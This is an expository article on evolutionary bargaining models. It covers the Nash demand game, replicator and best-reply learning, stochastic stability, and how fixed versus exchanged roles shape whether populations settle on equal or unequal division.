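# Fixed and exchanged roles in evolutionary models of bargaining and fairness

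## The bargaining game and three ways of assigning roles

Evolutionary models of bargaining are mathematical models and computer simulations of how a population comes to divide resources when its members learn from experience. They belong to evolutionary game theory, which began in biology as a way to study natural selection and was later used by economists and philosophers to study custom. In a typical model, many individuals meet in pairs to divide a resource, and they adjust their demands based on how earlier bargains went. The modeller then looks at which division, if any, the population settles on.

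Real populations have settled on very different norms for dividing things. Strangers who find money together usually split it equally. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits the property, and custom in the southern United States once required Black passengers to sit at the back of the bus. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, give both as examples of norms that allocate shares by who a person is. The models try to explain why some populations share equally and others by rank, when either arrangement can last once it is in place.

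Self-interest and good reasoning do not determine how two people will divide a good. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines two people who have come by a chocolate cake through luck, so that neither has any special claim to it. Each writes a final claim on a piece of paper and hands it to a referee, who eats the cake if the claims total more than 100 per cent. Skyrms expects almost everyone to claim half, and when the experimenters Nydegger and Owen had people divide a dollar, all of them split it evenly. Yet claims of two thirds and one third are just as stable, because a player who asked for more would leave both with nothing, and one who asked for less would get less. The same holds for every pair of positive claims that add up to the whole cake.

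The outcome is even less constrained when neither player knows what the other will claim. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) imagine that Jack demands 90 per cent because he expects Jill to demand 10, while Jill demands 75 because she expects Jack to demand 25. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, but both get nothing.

### The Nash demand game

The cake problem is a case of the Nash demand game, in which two players each name a share of a resource. If the shares add up to no more than the resource, each player gets the share they named. Otherwise, both get a fallback payoff, called the disagreement point, which is zero in the simplest version. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022), a survey of this literature, lists trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework among the situations researchers have modelled this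 way. In all of them, many divisions are possible, the parties rank those divisions differently, and too much aggression leaves both sides worse off.

A game with infinitely many demands is awkward to analyse, so most authors allow only a few. Axtell, Epstein and Young allow three, which are Low (30 of 100), Medium (50) and High (70). The exact numbers matter little compared with the structure of the game, as O'Connor points out for a version with demands of 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. The table gives the payoffs in the 30/50/70 game, with the row player's payoff first.

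| | Column demands High | Column demands Medium | Column demands Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row demands High** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **70, 30** |
| **Row demands Medium** | 0, 0 | **50, 50** | 50, 30 |
| **Row demands Low** | **30, 70** | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

The cells in bold are the Nash equilibria, the pairs of demands at which neither player could gain by changing only their own demand. We can find them by working out the best reply to each demand the other player might make. Against High, a demand of 30 brings 30 and anything larger brings nothing, so the best reply is Low. Against Medium, Low brings 30, Medium brings 50 and High brings nothing, so the best reply is Medium. Against Low, every demand succeeds, so the best reply is the largest, High. The two demands are best replies to each other in only three of the nine cells: High with Low, in either order, and Medium with Medium.

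These are the equilibria in pure strategies, in which neither player randomises. They are also strict, because a player who alone changes their demand does worse. All three use up the whole 100, whereas the other cells waste between 20 and all of it, so efficiency gives no reason to favour one of the three over the others. Only Medium with Medium is symmetric. Both players make the same demand, so neither needs to know anything about who the other is. To divide the 100 into 70 and 30, the players need some way to determine which of them demands the 70.

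### Two kinds of learning

The payoff table has no time in it. A learning rule adds time, and the models in this literature mostly use one of two.

Under the replicator dynamics, demands that do better than average spread and demands that do worse shrink. Alexander and Skyrms give the version that runs in separate generations. People from a very large population pair up at random, and the share of the population making a given demand changes as follows:

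*next share = current share × (average payoff of that demand ÷ average payoff in the whole population)*

Biologists devised the rule to model asexual reproduction, where a payoff is a number of offspring. When the rule is applied to culture, people copy one another's demands in proportion to how well those demands have done.

The starting population in O'Connor's lecture slides, *Dynamics of Inequity*, can illustrate the rule. In it, 20 per cent make the lowest of three demands, 50 per cent the middle one and 30 per cent the highest. In the 30/50/70 game, a Low demander gets 30 whatever the partner demands. A Medium demander gets 50 unless the partner demands High, which averages 0.7 × 50 = 35. A High demander gets 70 only from Low demanders, which averages 0.2 × 70 = 14. The population average is 27.7. In the next generation Medium rises from 50 per cent to about 63, High drops from 30 to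 15, and Low rises from 20 to 22, since 30 is slightly better than average. With fewer High demanders, the population average then climbs to roughly 36, which is above Low's payoff of 30, so Low begins to shrink as well.

The other rule is best reply to remembered opponents, with occasional errors. In the version that Axtell and colleagues use, each person remembers the demands of their last *m* opponents and takes the frequencies in that memory as the odds for the next encounter. Suppose a fraction *f*(Low) of the remembered opponents demanded Low and a fraction *f*(Medium) demanded Medium. The person then makes whichever demand has the highest expected payoff:

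*Low: 30; Medium: 50 × [f(Low) + f(Medium)]; High: 70 × f(Low)*

A player who remembers three Lows, five Mediums and two Highs expects 30 from demanding Low, 40 from Medium and 21 from High, and so demands Medium. A player who remembers five Mediums and five Highs expects only 25 from Medium, and so demands Low. Medium has a lower expected payoff than Low once more than 40 per cent of the remembered opponents demanded High.

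With a small probability ε, the person instead picks one of the three demands at random, by mistake or as an experiment. A random pick matches the best reply a third of the time, so an ε of 20 per cent produces departures from the best reply in about 13 per cent of choices. These errors keep the population from getting stuck permanently in whichever pattern of demands it reaches.

The replicator dynamics tracks only proportions in a population, without modeling individual beliefs. Under best reply, individuals hold beliefs, which can be wrong. Someone who has happened to meet only High demanders will ask for Low, even if most of the population is willing to share. If that person then meets someone who has met only Medium demanders, the first asks for 30, the second asks for 50, and 20 is wasted.

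### What counts as stable

A convention is a pattern of demands that persists because each player does best by following it when the others do. One example is the equity norm, in which everyone demands half, the Medium demand. If everyone remembers only Medium demands, everyone expects Medium and responds with Medium, which gives the next opponent another Medium demand to remember. Without errors, the population never changes.

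Three further terms describe different kinds of staying power, and later arguments turn on keeping them apart.

A strategy is **evolutionarily stable** if, once the whole population follows it, no small group of newcomers with a different strategy can do as well on average as the natives. Medium is evolutionarily stable in the 30/50/70 game because Medium demanders earn 50 each, while a few Low newcomers would earn 30 and a few High newcomers almost nothing. Low is not, because a High newcomer among Low demanders earns 70 against their 30. High is not either, because High demanders get nothing from one another and a Low newcomer gets 30. Alexander and Skyrms credit the economist Robert Sugden with the observation that demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy when two people divide a dollar. The definition applies to populations in which everyone follows the same strategy,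 but a mixture of demands can also be stable. In one such mixture, the fractious state, some people demand High, others demand Low, and part of the resource regularly goes to waste.

The **basin of attraction** of an outcome is the set of starting conditions from which the population reaches it. If an outcome resists invasion but has a tiny basin, few populations will reach it. Modellers estimate the size of a basin by running a simulation many times from random starting proportions and counting how often each outcome results.

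**Stochastically stable** describes an outcome that an observer would see almost all the time in the very long run when random errors are rare. The idea goes back to Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young. If people keep making errors, no outcome is permanent, because enough errors will eventually coincide to move the population out of any basin. Some basins take far more coinciding errors to leave than others, and as the error rate approaches zero, the share of time the population spends in the hardest ones to leave approaches one. The definition doesn't limit how long the population may take to reach them. Alexander and Skyrms consider a population of 10,000 that divides ten dimes and is stuck in a mixture of people who demand four and people who demand six. To escape, 1,334 of those who demand six would have to try five at the same time, which they imply would take a very long time to happen.

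### Three ways of assigning roles

So far the players have been indistinguishable. A role is a position in the bargain, such as landlord or tenant, on which a player's demand may depend. The models differ in whether players can see these positions and whether a person keeps the same one, but discussions of "the" evolutionary explanation of fairness often treat these cases as one. The rule *the first party demands 70, the second party demands 30* is enough to distinguish them.

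**No visible roles.** Two people meet, and nothing marks either of them as first or second. They cannot follow the rule because neither can tell which half of it applies. Each person makes the same demand of everyone, so a division of 70 and 30 comes about only when a High demander meets a Low one. Skyrms describes this as a "Darwinian Veil of Ignorance", in which payoffs depend on which strategies meet and not on who uses them. He claims that evolution behind this veil favours equal division but does not guarantee it.

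**Exchanged roles.** The players can see who is first and who is second, but the same person is sometimes one and sometimes the other. In a market where every trader both buys and sells, "buyer" and "seller" are roles of this kind. So are "host" and "visitor" among neighbours who call on each other. A strategy now has two parts, a demand for each role, and the rule becomes perfectly workable. Both players know who is to ask for the 70, both are making their best reply, and nothing goes to waste. Someone who holds each role half the time receives

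*½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50*

per bargain on average, exactly what the equity norm would have given. Young's claim, in work published in 1993, is that equal division is nevertheless the stochastically stable outcome when people on the two sides of a bargain sometimes change places.

**Fixed roles.** Players can see the roles, and each person keeps the same one permanently, usually as a member of a group. In the model of Axtell, Epstein and Young, everyone carries a tag, a visible mark such as eye colour that has no bearing on competence or anything else of economic importance. People remember each past opponent's tag and demand, and respond to brown-eyed opponents based on their experience with brown-eyed opponents. If blue-eyed people are always the first party when the groups meet, they receive 70 each time and brown-eyed people receive 30. O'Connor calls the tag a symmetry breaker because it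 supplies the information that an unequal division needs. Axtell and colleagues claim that such a discriminatory convention can arise by chance and last a very long time, even though equal division is more stable in the very long run. O'Connor goes further and argues that, because every known society has social categories, these models should lead us to expect inequity.

| | No visible roles | Exchanged roles | Fixed roles |
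|---|---|---|---|
| What a demand can depend on | Nothing about the other player | Who is first in this bargain | Which group the other player belongs to |
| Can people follow "first 70, second 30"? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payoffs in a single bargain under the rule | – | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| Each person's average under the rule | – | 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 |

### Equality in each bargain and equality over a lifetime

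A single bargain has the same payoffs and best replies whether roles are fixed or exchanged, so an observer would have to watch the same people in more than one bargain to tell which system a population uses. When people exchange roles, they can end up with equal shares over a lifetime even if each bargain is unequal.

There are intermediate cases. If a person is the first party in a fraction *q* of their bargains, the rule gives them 30 + 40*q* on average. Someone who is first half the time averages 50, someone who is first three times out of four averages 60, and someone who is first one time in four averages 40. Permanent first parties (*q* = 1) get 70 and permanent second parties (*q* = 0) get 30. Even when group membership decides who is first, a person's overall average can fall between 30 and 70, because the rule applies only when the groups meet. If members of each group split equally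 among themselves and half of everyone's bargains are within their own group, the overall averages are 60 and 40.

Exchanging roles also takes time to even out people's shares, which is a problem for anyone who cannot get through the week on 30. If two people strictly take turns, their totals are equal after every second bargain. If a coin toss assigns the roles each time, a person's average share after *n* bargains typically differs from 50 by about 20/√*n*, which is 10 after four bargains and 2 after a hundred.

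A coin toss can also take the place of dividing a good. Axtell and colleagues remark that a bus seat, which two people cannot share, becomes divisible if each has an equal chance of sitting in it. The amounts they receive tend to even out only if the coin is tossed many times. Skyrms discusses a related case from moral philosophy, in which two people must agree on a division before a referee decides who gets which part. If the referee tosses a fair coin and both people care only about the amount they can expect, a split of 99 per cent and 1 per cent is as good to them as an even one. Skyrms draws this result from John Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance. In John Rawls's version, the parties guard against getting the worst part, so they choose 50 and 50. If a single coin toss at birth assigned each person a permanent role, everyone could expect 50 before the toss under the rule of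 70 and 30, but half of them would then get 30 for the rest of their lives.

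## Why a population without visible roles tends towards equal division

When bargainers cannot tell one another apart, people who make the same demand also have to bargain with each other. Half is the only demand that everyone can make without wasting part of the resource, and the only one that is evolutionarily stable.

Brian Skyrms used this point to explain equal sharing, first in a 1994 article, *Sex and Justice*, and then in *Evolution of the Social Contract*. Skyrms begins the book with the question of why there are roughly as many males as females, which Darwin nearly answered and the geneticist Ronald Fisher later explained in full. When males are scarce, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, so the numbers even out without any animal aiming for balance. Skyrms proposes that equal sharing could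 have spread in a similar way, because people who demanded half did better than those who demanded either more or less.

In Skyrms's simplest model, individuals demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake, and the demands spread or shrink under the replicator dynamics. The population can settle into a state where everyone demands half, or one where half the population demands a third and the rest demand two thirds. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, rebuilt the model with finite populations before criticising it, and closely reproduced his results. Equal division has the larger basin of attraction, but the mixture's is also substantial.

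Alexander and Skyrms ran the replicator dynamics on a finer version of the game, in which two people divide ten dimes, from 100,000 randomly chosen starting populations. Of these, 62,209 ended with everyone demanding five dimes, 27,469 with a mixture of people who demand four and people who demand six, 8,801 with a mixture of threes and sevens, and the remaining 1,521 with more lopsided mixtures. When they changed how finely the players could divide the money, the share ending in equal division stayed between 57 and 63 per cent.

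Most populations that don't reach equal division come close to it. In each of these mixtures, everyone averages the lower of the two demands, so people in the four-and-six mixture average four dimes instead of five. With a hundred pennies, the most common mixture is 49 and 51, and everyone in it averages 49. The percentages are calculated as if every starting population were equally likely, but nobody knows where real populations started. D'Arms and colleagues accept that the model makes equal division more likely than not, but call the explanation "statistical at best".

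### The fractious state

In the 30/50/70 game, the rival to equal division is the fractious state. Suppose that there are no Medium players and that a fraction *h* of the population demands High. A Low player gets 30 from anyone. A High player gets 70 from Low players and nothing from other High players, which averages 70 × (1 − *h*). The two do equally well when

*70 × (1 − h) = 30, so h = 4/7, or about 57 per cent*

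If High players become more common than that, they meet each other more often and earn less than 30. If they become less common, they earn more than 30 and increase again. The sex ratio corrects itself in the same way, because the rarer type does better in both cases, but the balance in this bargaining population is wasteful.

Everyone in the fractious state averages 30, instead of the 50 they would get under the equity norm, because an average of 40 out of every 100 is wasted. In about 33 per cent of bargains, two High players meet and lose everything. In another 18 per cent, two Low players meet and leave 40 of the 100 unclaimed. Players divide the full 100 only in the remaining 49 per cent, when High meets Low.

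Even so, no individual can start the move to equal division. A lone Medium player reaches agreement only with Low players, who make up three sevenths of the population, and so earns 50 × 3/7, or about 21. Since everyone else earns 30, the Medium demand dies out. Medium players earn as much as Low players only when the share of High players has fallen to 40 per cent. If only High players switch to Medium, about 17 per cent of the population must do so together. The same calculation for ten dimes gives Alexander and Skyrms's figure of 1,334 people in 10,000.

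A population can reach this state from an ordinary starting mix. Suppose 50 per cent demand Low, 10 per cent Medium and 40 per cent High. Low and Medium players both average 30 and High players average 35, so under the replicator dynamics High rises to about 44 per cent in the next generation. Medium players then average only 28, less than Low players get, and their share keeps shrinking.

### When people meet their own kind

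So far, partners have met at random. Skyrms found that equal division does much better if people who make the same demand meet more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this assortment, or positive correlation. In his version, everyone meets their own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Two Medium players get 50 each, two Low players get 30 each and two High players get nothing, so Medium players gain most from meeting their own type.

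Consider a rare Medium player in the fractious state. With probability *r* the partner is another Medium player, which contributes 50*r* to the average. Otherwise the partner is random, and the bargain succeeds only if the partner demands Low. Assortment has also changed the mixture, because High players now meet each other more often and cannot be as numerous. The mixture balances when Low players make up 3/7 ÷ (1 − *r*) of the population. The chance of drawing a random partner who turns out to be Low is 1 − *r* times that share, which is 3/7 again. The newcomer therefore averages

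*50r + 50 × 3/7 = 50r + 21.4*

This exceeds 30 once *r* passes about 0.17. Above that value, a few Medium players earn more than everyone around them, and their number grows. For Skyrms's demands of a third, a half and two thirds, the threshold is one sixth. That fits his simulations, in which the mixture virtually disappeared at *r* = 0.2 and every starting population containing all three demands went to equal division.

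A modest amount of assortment thus turns a likely outcome into an almost certain one, so the explanation depends heavily on the source of the assortment. Skyrms suggested that like tends to meet like because populations do not disperse much. D'Arms and colleagues reply that this might hold for genes, but that Skyrms offers no evidence of genes for bargaining demands. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* raises a separate objection to the genetic reading, arguing that a very different picture emerges once the model represents the genes behind the dispositions. Skyrms also wants the model to cover learning and imitation. Children who learn from their parents and bargain with the people they grew up with would provide some assortment. People who choose their demands for their own advantage might not. In a population that mostly demands Low, such a person would do best to demand High, and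 would become less like their neighbours.

In Skyrms's version, High players also meet each other more often than chance, and they get nothing from those meetings. D'Arms and colleagues reran their simulation with assortment only among players who demand half, again at 0.2, and the mixture came back. This is because the mixture keeps its original proportions when High players meet each other no more often than chance, so a rare Medium player in the 30/50/70 game averages 50*r* + 21.4 × (1 − *r*), which exceeds 30 only when *r* is above 0.30. In the game with thirds and halves, removing this assortment among High players doubles the threshold from one sixth to one third.

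D'Arms and colleagues then let players who demand two thirds avoid one another to the same degree that players who demand half seek one another out. The basin of the mixture grew by about 67 per cent. Greedy players who avoid each other can become more numerous before they start to spoil one another's bargains, so a newcomer who demands half finds fewer modest partners. When the model also reduced players' payoffs for the effort of being choosy, the basin grew by roughly another 13 per cent, because modest players don't need to search and so lose nothing.

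Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, expect much the same result wherever people choose their partners. A greedy player wants a modest partner, a fair player wants anyone who is not greedy, and a modest player does not care. They also point out that Skyrms allowed each person only one fixed demand. Tossing a coin between demands of a third and two thirds is also an evolutionarily stable strategy. A population of coin-tossers wastes as much as the mixture of greedy and modest players, and is harder for assortment to dislodge. In the 30/50/70 game, where the corresponding random strategy is to demand High four times in seven, a rare Medium player needs an *r* above 0.30 even if everyone assorts. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether demanding half or randomising is more robust.

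### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms found that assortment can arise without anyone choosing it when players bargain with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid, where each player divided ten dimes with each of the eight players around them. Players then added up their takings and copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. From random starting points, more than 99.5 per cent of the runs ended with everyone demanding five dimes. In every exception, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had demanded five at the start. Reaching equal division took about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics.

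If a straight edge separates people who demand five from a mixture of people who demand four or six, a player one row behind the edge on the equal side meets only fives and collects 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. On the other side, the best-placed player at the edge demands six, succeeds with five neighbours who demand four, fails with the three fives opposite, and collects 5 × 6 = 30. The fives facing this player collect 35. Players on the equal side never see a six who has done better than the highest-earning five next to them, so none of them switches, and the patch of fives spreads outwards.

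A population that starts without any fives can reach equal division in the same way. When Alexander and Skyrms left that demand out, the grid fell into a repeating cycle of fours and sixes. They then allowed occasional random experiments, and once a very small clump of fives appeared, it took over the grid. Among strangers, 1,334 people had to experiment at once for fives to take over.

Unlike in the earlier model, however, the players had fixed neighbours and copied the best performer they could see. To separate the two effects, Alexander and Skyrms kept the copying rule but gave each player eight new random partners in every generation. Equal division then won only 68 per cent of the time. With fixed neighbours, copying in proportion to success gave almost exactly the same result as copying the best performer. The table compares the outcomes in the ten-dime game.

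| Where the population ended | Strangers, replicator dynamics | Strangers, copying the best of eight | Neighbours, copying the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands five | 62.2% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Fours and sixes | 27.5% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Threes and sevens | 8.8% | 5.5% | 0% |
| More lopsided mixtures | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

This partly answers D'Arms and colleagues. Neighbours come to resemble each other because they copy each other, and greedy players cannot move away from greedy neighbours. But the answer works only if people imitate their neighbours and stay in one place. Freeborn (2023), in *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games*, summarises later simulations by Alexander in which players make their best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them. Random experiments can then keep the players from coordinating at all. The difference makes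 sense, since a player who imitates a Low neighbour demands Low, while the best reply to that neighbour is to demand High.

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, accepts part of the objection. Negative correlation, where people tend to meet those unlike themselves, can sustain the mixture of greedy and modest players if it puts players who ask for half at enough of a disadvantage. Negative correlation that lets greedy players outdo everyone undermines itself, because they run out of modest players to exploit. He also reports that equal division benefits when players can send costless signals before they bargain and respond to the signals they receive. Players who ask for half then come to cooperate with each other, and greedy players come to avoid each other, as D'Arms and colleagues supposed. Both patterns fade, but by then the basin of equal division has become much larger.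 The ability to recognise other types therefore does not by itself favour the mixture of greedy and modest players. The result depends on how people acquire that ability and how they use it.

### From demanding half to a sense of justice

Skyrms described his result as, perhaps, "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice". Several critics doubted even that. In *Games Social Animals Play*, Kitcher (1999) distinguishes behaving in a certain way from having an attitude towards how others behave. If a greedy newcomer appears among people who demand half, the model predicts that the newcomer's demand will die out, but nothing in the model gives the others a reason to resent the newcomer, or to distinguish taking more than a fair share from any other conflict of interest. A population could follow the equity norm perfectly without thinking of it as fair.

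Barrett and colleagues object that a disposition to demand half captures at most one part of justice, since many people think a larger share should go to whoever needs the resource more or did more to produce it. They add that justice has meant different things in different societies, and that Skyrms offers no evidence of a universal core. They also suggest that people in the laboratory may demand half for a reason unrelated to ethics. A player might think "the other person is just like me, so whatever I do, they will do too", and would then demand half because it is the largest demand that two people can both make successfully. The experiments on dividing money therefore do not show that the players were applying a norm of fairness.

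The critics also question whether early humans played this game at all. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to believe that our ancestors named their shares simultaneously and lost everything if together they asked for too much. Kitcher thinks that in most disputes over a fruit tree or a safe place, one party was strong enough to take it. He also asks why anyone would defer to a referee, and why a referee with the power to enforce the rules would not simply keep the cake. D'Arms and colleagues themselves offer a partial answer. The food may spoil while two people argue, or a fight may do more harm than the food is worth, so both can lose without a referee. But such disputes usually arise between people who know each other and can therefore choose whom to deal with.

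Kitcher argues that early humans needed allies, that others watched how they bargained, and that undemanding people made more attractive partners. He develops the point for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. A weak individual may do best to accept poor offers if this brings more invitations to join in. The 30/50/70 game leaves this out because everyone gets the same number of bargains. The omission could matter a great deal, since someone who asks for 30 and attracts two partners ends up with 60, more than someone who holds out for 50 and attracts one.

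*Reply to critics* (Skyrms, 1999) defends the Nash demand game as a model of social exchange in general. Skyrms considers it at least as important for a theory of the social contract as the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation. He also argues that the replicator dynamics can be justified as a model of imitation, so the explanation need not rest on genes. This makes the game more relevant to ordinary life, where failing to agree often does leave both sides worse off. But the model still lacks the resentment that Kitcher found missing, which would require people who care how the shares compare.

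### A taste for fairness

Christian Torsell has built a model of this kind. In Torsell (2026), in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, the population contains two types of people, and evolution acts on what they care about instead of directly on their demands. Selfish people value only their own share. Fair-minded people dislike any gap between the shares, whichever side of it they are on. Their satisfaction with a bargain is

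*own share − α × (difference between the two shares)*

where α measures how much the gap bothers them. Suppose two people divide 10 units and may demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. With α at 0.25, a fair-minded person who gets 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 values the outcome at only 1.25. The number of offspring each type leaves still depends on the units they actually receive, so a dislike of inequality survives only if it pays.

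Each person bargains 50 times with a single partner. They start with random beliefs about what the partner will demand, update them after every round, and make the demand they expect to satisfy them most. Torsell simulated 100,000 of these 50-round lifetimes for each pairing. Two selfish people ended with an equal split in about 82 per cent of runs, a selfish and a fair-minded person in about 90 per cent, and two fair-minded people in about 95 per cent. The table gives the average number of units received over a lifetime. Equal division in every round would give each person 250.

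| | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish person receives** | 228 | 223 |
| **Fair-minded person receives** | 236 | 234 |

A fair-minded person does better than a selfish one with either kind of partner. The fair-minded type therefore takes over from any starting share above zero, under any rule that makes types with higher average payoffs grow faster. Fair-minded people do better partly because they are reluctant to settle for 2.5. When a mixed pair ends up with an unequal split, the fair-minded person gets the larger share about three times as often as the selfish one. Two fair-minded people also reach a stable division in fewer than three rounds on average, compared with about six for two selfish people, so they lose less to early failed bargains.

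These advantages come from the learning process. At α = 0.25 the same three pairs of demands are equilibria for every combination of types, so looking only at equilibria would not show how often or how quickly each pair of players reaches them. The fair-minded type also succeeds without knowing its partner's type. Torsell contrasts this with a 2023 model by Kim and Lee, in which aversion to inequality evolved when players knew each other's type but did not survive when they were uncertain of it.

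The result depends partly on the starting beliefs, however. A selfish person who thinks all three demands equally likely expects 2.5 units from asking for 2.5, 3.3 from asking for 5 and 2.5 from asking for 7.5, and so asks for half before learning anything. Torsell's simulations also include only selfish and fair-minded people. They show that a dislike of inequality can beat plain selfishness, but not whether it would beat a dislike of getting less than the partner with no dislike of getting more. Someone with that one-sided attitude might keep the advantage of refusing poor splits while remaining ready to take good ones. Unlike Skyrms's bargainers, fair-minded people care how shares compare, but this is not resentment, since they dislike a gap in their own favour just as much.

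### Inventing the demands

In all these models the modeller decides in advance which demands are possible and always includes half, which helps equal division emerge. In Freeborn's model, two players instead start with no demands. In each round a player either invents a new demand, drawn at random between nothing and the whole resource, or repeats an earlier one. The more a demand has earned, the more likely the player is to repeat it. As successful demands build up, the players invent new ones less often.

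Over 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, the players used 78 per cent of the resource on average. Their fairness score was 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that both received the same. If the score is one minus the gap between their average rewards, one player typically got about 49 per cent of the resource and the other about 30. Freeborn describes the players as falling into traps, in which one player happens to earn well from a high demand early on. The other then gets nothing when it demands a lot, so it learns to demand little. Both players have almost stopped experimenting by the time it would be worth looking for a better arrangement.

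Forgetting can weaken the trap, but the effect depends on how players forget. When players gradually lost the demands they had relied on most, a moderate rate of forgetting raised both efficiency and fairness to 0.87. When they lost demands at random, regardless of past success, efficiency rose as high as 0.90 but fairness fell to 0.74, because an unlucky player could forget every high demand before any of them succeeded. Heavy forgetting of either kind pushed fairness close to 1, but only because players were then making almost random demands and wasting about two thirds of the resource.

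Freeborn's players also differ from Skyrms's strangers because each faces the same partner throughout, as Torsell's do. One player can therefore learn to ask that partner in particular for 70 while the other learns to ask for 30, and nothing goes to waste. About 18 per cent of Torsell's selfish pairs settled on an unequal split of this sort. Among strangers without visible roles, the same two demands would produce the fractious state.

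## What happens when bargainers change places

Once players can see who is first and who is second, a population can escape the fractious state. Suppose a few people in that state start to follow the rule "demand 70 when first, 30 when second". Against everyone else they average 30, like the rest of the population, because High and Low both earn 30 in that state. Against each other they divide the full 100 and average 50, so the rule spreads and the waste disappears. But the population could just as well have adopted "first 30, second 70" or equal division, and any of the three persists once everyone expects it.

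In *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young asked which convention lasts longest if people occasionally make mistakes. He considered both people who always keep the same role and people who sometimes change places. The result for changing places builds on the result for fixed roles, so fixed roles are discussed first.

### Landlords and tenants

Young's model has two separate populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, one landlord and one tenant meet at random and play the Nash demand game over a harvest. Their demands go into a record of the last *m* bargains. Before making a demand, a landlord looks at a random sample of what tenants asked for in those bargains and makes the best reply to it. A tenant does the same with the landlords' past demands. Landlords sample a fraction *a* of the record and tenants a fraction *b*. Occasionally,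 someone makes a random demand instead.

A convention is a record in which every bargain contains the same two demands, which add up to the whole harvest. If landlords have always asked for 60 and tenants for 40, every possible sample leads the next landlord to ask for 60 and the next tenant for 40. Agastya (1994) restates the model in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* and states that if each side samples less than half of the record, a population that makes no errors is certain to settle on some convention eventually. With such small samples, several people in a row can happen to draw the same part of a mixed record and make the same demand, which starts a pattern for others to follow.

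Without errors, the population could settle on any division of the harvest, depending on how the early bargains went. Young finds the stochastically stable division by counting the errors needed to move the population away from each one.

### Counting the errors

Suppose landlords and tenants in the 30/50/70 game each sample 20 past bargains, and the convention is equal division. Some tenants then demand 70 by mistake. A landlord who finds *k* of these demands in the sample expects 50 × (1 − *k*/20) from asking for 50, and is sure of 30 from asking for 30. The two are equal when *k* is 8, so eight errors can be enough to make the landlord ask for 30.

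Now suppose the convention gives landlords 70 and tenants 30, but *k* out of 20 tenants demand 50 by mistake. A landlord who asks for 70 can expect 70 × (1 − *k*/20), while one who asks for 50 is sure to get it. Six errors are enough to make 50 the better demand, and every other way of leaving either convention takes at least as many.

The rest of the change can happen without further mistakes. Several landlords in a row may draw samples containing the stray demands and so ask for less. Tenants who later sample those bargains learn that they can safely ask for more, and their demands become the new precedent.

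When errors are rare, eight are much less likely to coincide than six. If each error has a probability of 1 in 100, for example, eight particular errors are 10,000 times less likely to coincide than six. Equal division is therefore stochastically stable.

Nobody in this example changes places. Fixed roles therefore also lead to equal division in the long run if the two populations are alike, which is easy to miss when people present fixed roles as the source of inequality. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, gives another example, in which principals and agents choose among three contracts. One is worth 5 to the principal and 1 to the agent, another is worth 1 and 5, and a compromise is worth 3 to each. If the two sides choose different contracts, both get nothing. By the same kind of count, a quarter of one side must err together to move the population from an unequal contract to the compromise,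 but three eighths must err together to move it back. This makes the compromise the stable norm. Axtell and colleagues note, however, that such calculations are less helpful for describing the short and intermediate run.

Young's general result allows much finer demands. Let the landlord's share be *x* and the tenant's 1 − *x*, and let *u* and *v* measure how much utility each side gets from its share. By lowering a demand by one small step *δ*, the landlord gives up a little utility for certain. By holding out, the landlord risks losing all of *u*(*x*). Giving way becomes the better choice when the fraction of stray demands in the sample reaches

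*[u(x) − u(x − δ)] ÷ u(x), which is roughly δ × u′(x) ÷ u(x)*

Here *u*′(*x*) is the rate at which the landlord's utility rises with a slightly larger share. Multiplying by the size of each side's sample gives the number of errors that would make it concede:

*landlords: a × m × δ × u′(x) ÷ u(x)*

*tenants: b × m × δ × v′(1 − x) ÷ v(1 − x)*

A convention is only as secure as the smaller of these two numbers. As *x* rises, landlords have more to lose from a failed bargain and concede sooner, while tenants have less to lose and concede later. The smaller number is therefore at its largest when the two are equal:

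*a × u′(x) ÷ u(x) = b × v′(1 − x) ÷ v(1 − x)*

This is also the condition for the share that maximises *u(x)ᵃ · v(1 − x)ᵇ*. When *a* and *b* are equal, that share is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. John Nash had proposed it decades earlier for two fully rational bargainers, but even people who merely follow precedent reach the same division.

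The count leaves out mistakes in which people ask for too little, which give the other side a reason to ask for more. When the possible divisions are fine, these mistakes hardly matter except near the extremes. At an equal split, for example, a landlord would gain by demanding nearly everything only once such mistakes made up about half the sample.

Agastya's proof also explains why the population usually follows the convention that is hardest to leave. From every other convention, the easiest step leads towards this one, so the population can reach it by easiest steps alone. To spend most of its time anywhere else, the population would have to keep leaving this convention, which is harder than leaving any other.

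### How information and risk change the shares

Suppose landlords and tenants value the harvest the same way, but landlords sample 200 past bargains and tenants only 100. The formula becomes *x*² × (1 − *x*), which is largest when landlords receive two thirds. The table shows how many errors would make each side give up one unit out of 100, before rounding up.

| Landlords' share | Errors that make landlords concede | Errors that make tenants concede |
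|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 67 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 75 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

At equal division, two stray demands among 100 are enough to make a tenant concede, while a landlord must see four among 200. The division therefore tends to move in the landlords' favour until they have so much to lose that they concede as easily as tenants.

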